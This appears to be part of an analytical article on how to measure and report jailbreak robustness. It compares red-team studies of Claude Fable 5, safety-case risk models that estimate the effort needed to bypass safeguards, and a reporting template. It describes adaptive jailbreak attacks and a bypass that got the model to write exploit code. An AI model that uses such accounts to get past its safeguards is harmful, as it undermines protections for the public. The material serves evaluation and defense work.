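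Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later system for more than 1,700 hours without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model. This result alone doesn't demonstrate an improvement, because if testers found an average of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 1,700 hours 63 percent of the time.

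### Why Claude Fable 5 counts as both broken and unbroken

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and said that thousands of hours of pre-launch testing by the US government, AISI and other organizations had produced no universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). Timm and colleagues found none in July either. But in June the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) counted 702 harmful answers from the same model, according to the first version of its *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). The revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), gives 620.

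| | Timm and colleagues | Franco |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a break | One attack works on more than 75 percent of the requests in a domain | The model answers one request, and at least four of five judges call the answer harmful |
| Attack family | Fixed attacks only | Fixed attacks, and attacks that adapt to the model's replies |
| Harms | Weapons and cyberattacks | Ten categories, from insults to child safety |
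| Breaks on Fable 5 | None | 620 |

The two results are compatible. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues left out, account for 570 of the 620 breaks. A set of fixed obfuscation attacks produced 17 breaks in almost 47,000 attempts, so both studies found Fable 5 highly resistant to fixed attacks. Six of the 620 breaks concerned cybersecurity, while 182 concerned ethical and social harms such as hate speech, which Timm and colleagues didn't test. Franco also attacked each request separately, so the 620 breaks don't show that any one attack would work on most requests in a domain.

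The judging rule accounts for the change from 702 to 620. The first version used three judges, but one of them confirmed nearly everything, so a single vote decided the verdict. The five new judges disagree considerably. On the two attacks that Franco ran against every model, the break rate on Fable 5 is 4.5 percent if one judge is enough, 2.7 percent if four must agree, and 0.8 percent if all five must.

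Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44 percent of these attempts. When it did answer, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded about 10 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as on the older Opus 4.8. Not answering is a real defense, so the overall rate is the right one to report for the system as tested. But a version that answers more often could lose the advantage. Fable 5.1 answered 76 percent of attempts and broke more often, though Franco attacked it with a different attacker model, which may explain part of the difference. Franco didn't model the filters and monitoring around a deployed product, but expects them to reduce attack success further.

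A much narrower break had larger consequences. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported its return on July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the bypass minor because less capable models could do the same things. It adds that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

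A new filter blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though an attacker who keeps trying could still get through. Anthropic responds that whatever gets through lacks the detail a cyberattacker would need. This claim is about what counts as a break, and outside testers would have to check it separately.

Anthropic has also disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company concluded some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. Testers can mistake another model's output for Fable 5's because Anthropic's system can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, so they should log which model gave each answer.

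### Effort estimates in a safety case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use and environment. For misuse, it distinguishes two forms. An inability case is an argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so it doesn't depend on jailbreak tests. A control case assumes the model has the capability and relies on safeguards, so the effort needed to get past them is part of the argument.

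Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical developer:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one path to large-scale harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get as many answered as they can. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 against what the unguarded model would give. For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent.
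3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban. The developer adds that time whenever a red-teamer would have been banned.
4. The developer combines and extrapolates the curves to estimate E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

The estimate then goes into a model of annual risk,

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of serious attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the second case uses the success probability with an unguarded assistant, but the definitions call for the one with no AI at all.)

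Safeguards enter the model as a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards, and Q is the number of requests an unimpeded attacker makes per day. An attacker who needs r answers has the same chance of success as without safeguards, but succeeds E(r) later.

Overstating the immune fraction can make this delay infinite. Suppose the 200 prompts represent one path to harm, an attacker needs answers to 150 of them, and each automated attempt takes five seconds. Under the Weibull cure model, 31 percent of the prompts are immune, so the attacker can never get more than 138 answers and the calculated risk from this path is zero. The beta-geometric model fits the first 100 attempts about as well, but it predicts that the attacker will have 150 answers after trying each unbroken prompt up to 500 times. That is about 34,500 attempts,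 which take 48 hours. At five requests a day, the work would take 30 days without safeguards and 32 with them.

The first model predicts that an attacker willing to spend six weeks has no chance of success, and the second predicts the same chance as with no safeguards. Account bans could add much more delay, but the developer would have to measure that separately. Clymer and colleagues want every input to be conservative, which here means treating the unbroken prompts as slow to break unless there is direct evidence that they are immune, such as a filter with known rules. They also warn that too much caution raises false alarms and burdens developers for no benefit. Extending the test can reduce that burden by replacing part of the extrapolation with measurements.

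In another part of the safety case, which doesn't use the immune fraction, Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level. They assume the developer can fix the problem or restrict access within one month of noticing it, which leaves about two months to notice. They therefore call for red-teaming to continue throughout deployment. A developer who believes a third of the requests are immune may see less reason to keep looking, and could notice a jailbreak too late. The argument fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

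### A reporting template

The last column fills in the template for the invented 200-prompt test, with made-up settings where necessary.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version, filters, sampling settings, dates | Model A, version 2, filters on, temperature 1, tested March 2 to 9 with no updates |
| Unit and sample | What can break, and how the tester chose the units | 200 requests drawn at random from a list of 2,000 about fraud |
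| Break | The rule, the detail required, and whether one answer is enough | One answer with usable steps, confirmed by a person |
| Verdict checks | Errors found in both directions | People confirmed all 121 breaks. They read 3,000 of the 7,900 failed attempts on unbroken requests and found no missed break, so at most six are likely |
| Attack family | How the tester drew attempts, whether they adapt, the attacker model and its access | Random rewordings by one open model, independent of earlier answers, with no access to filter scores |
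| Effort | The unit of effort, the follow-up for each request and the reasons for stopping | Up to 100 attempts per request, about 10,500 in total. Testing stopped only at a break or at the limit |
| Result | Share unbroken, with an interval | 79 of 200, or 39.5 percent (95 percent interval 33 to 46) |
| Forecast | Budget, models tried, range | 20 to 31 percent unbroken after 1,000 attempts, from three models that fit |
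| Immune fraction | Estimate and its basis, or "not established" | Not established. Values from 0 to about 45 percent fit, and follow-up was too short |
| Not covered | Attacks and conditions left out | Adaptive attacks, human experts, other languages |
| Retest | Changes that end the claim | A new model version, changed filters or a stronger attacker model |

For cyber jailbreaks, the entry on what counts as a break could use Anthropic's draft severity scale. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

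The completed example supports this claim: "In a test of 200 fraud requests, 39.5 percent produced no usable answer in up to 100 random rewordings each (95 percent interval 33 to 46 percent). We expect 20 to 31 percent to survive 1,000 rewordings, and have not established that any request is immune." Someone who trusted the Weibull fit alone might write that "31 percent of fraud requests are immune to jailbreaks". That claim leaves out the attack family and presents an estimate from one model as a finding, when several models fit the data well.

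### Questions for someone else's claim

1. Does a break mean one harmful answer, or one attack that works on most requests? A model can have no known universal jailbreak and still answer hundreds of harmful requests.
2. Did the attacks adapt to the model's replies, and how capable was the attacker? If the attacker was an older or smaller model, ask for a repeat with a current one.
3. How much effort went into each unit? A large total may consist of many short attempts by different people.
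4. What could the testers see? Hours spent with access to filter scores aren't comparable with hours spent without it.
5. Is the tested system the one in use? Ask about filters switched off for the test, changes since then, and requests passed to another model.
6. Who checked the verdicts? Confirmed breaks rule out false alarms, but only a sample of the failed attempts can reveal missed breaks.
7. Would the number improve if the testers had simply tried more attacks and failed? If so, it is partly a measure of their budget and shouldn't be used to rank models.
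8. Where does any "never" come from? If the answer is a fitted curve, ask for the estimate at half the budget and for the best fit with no immune group.
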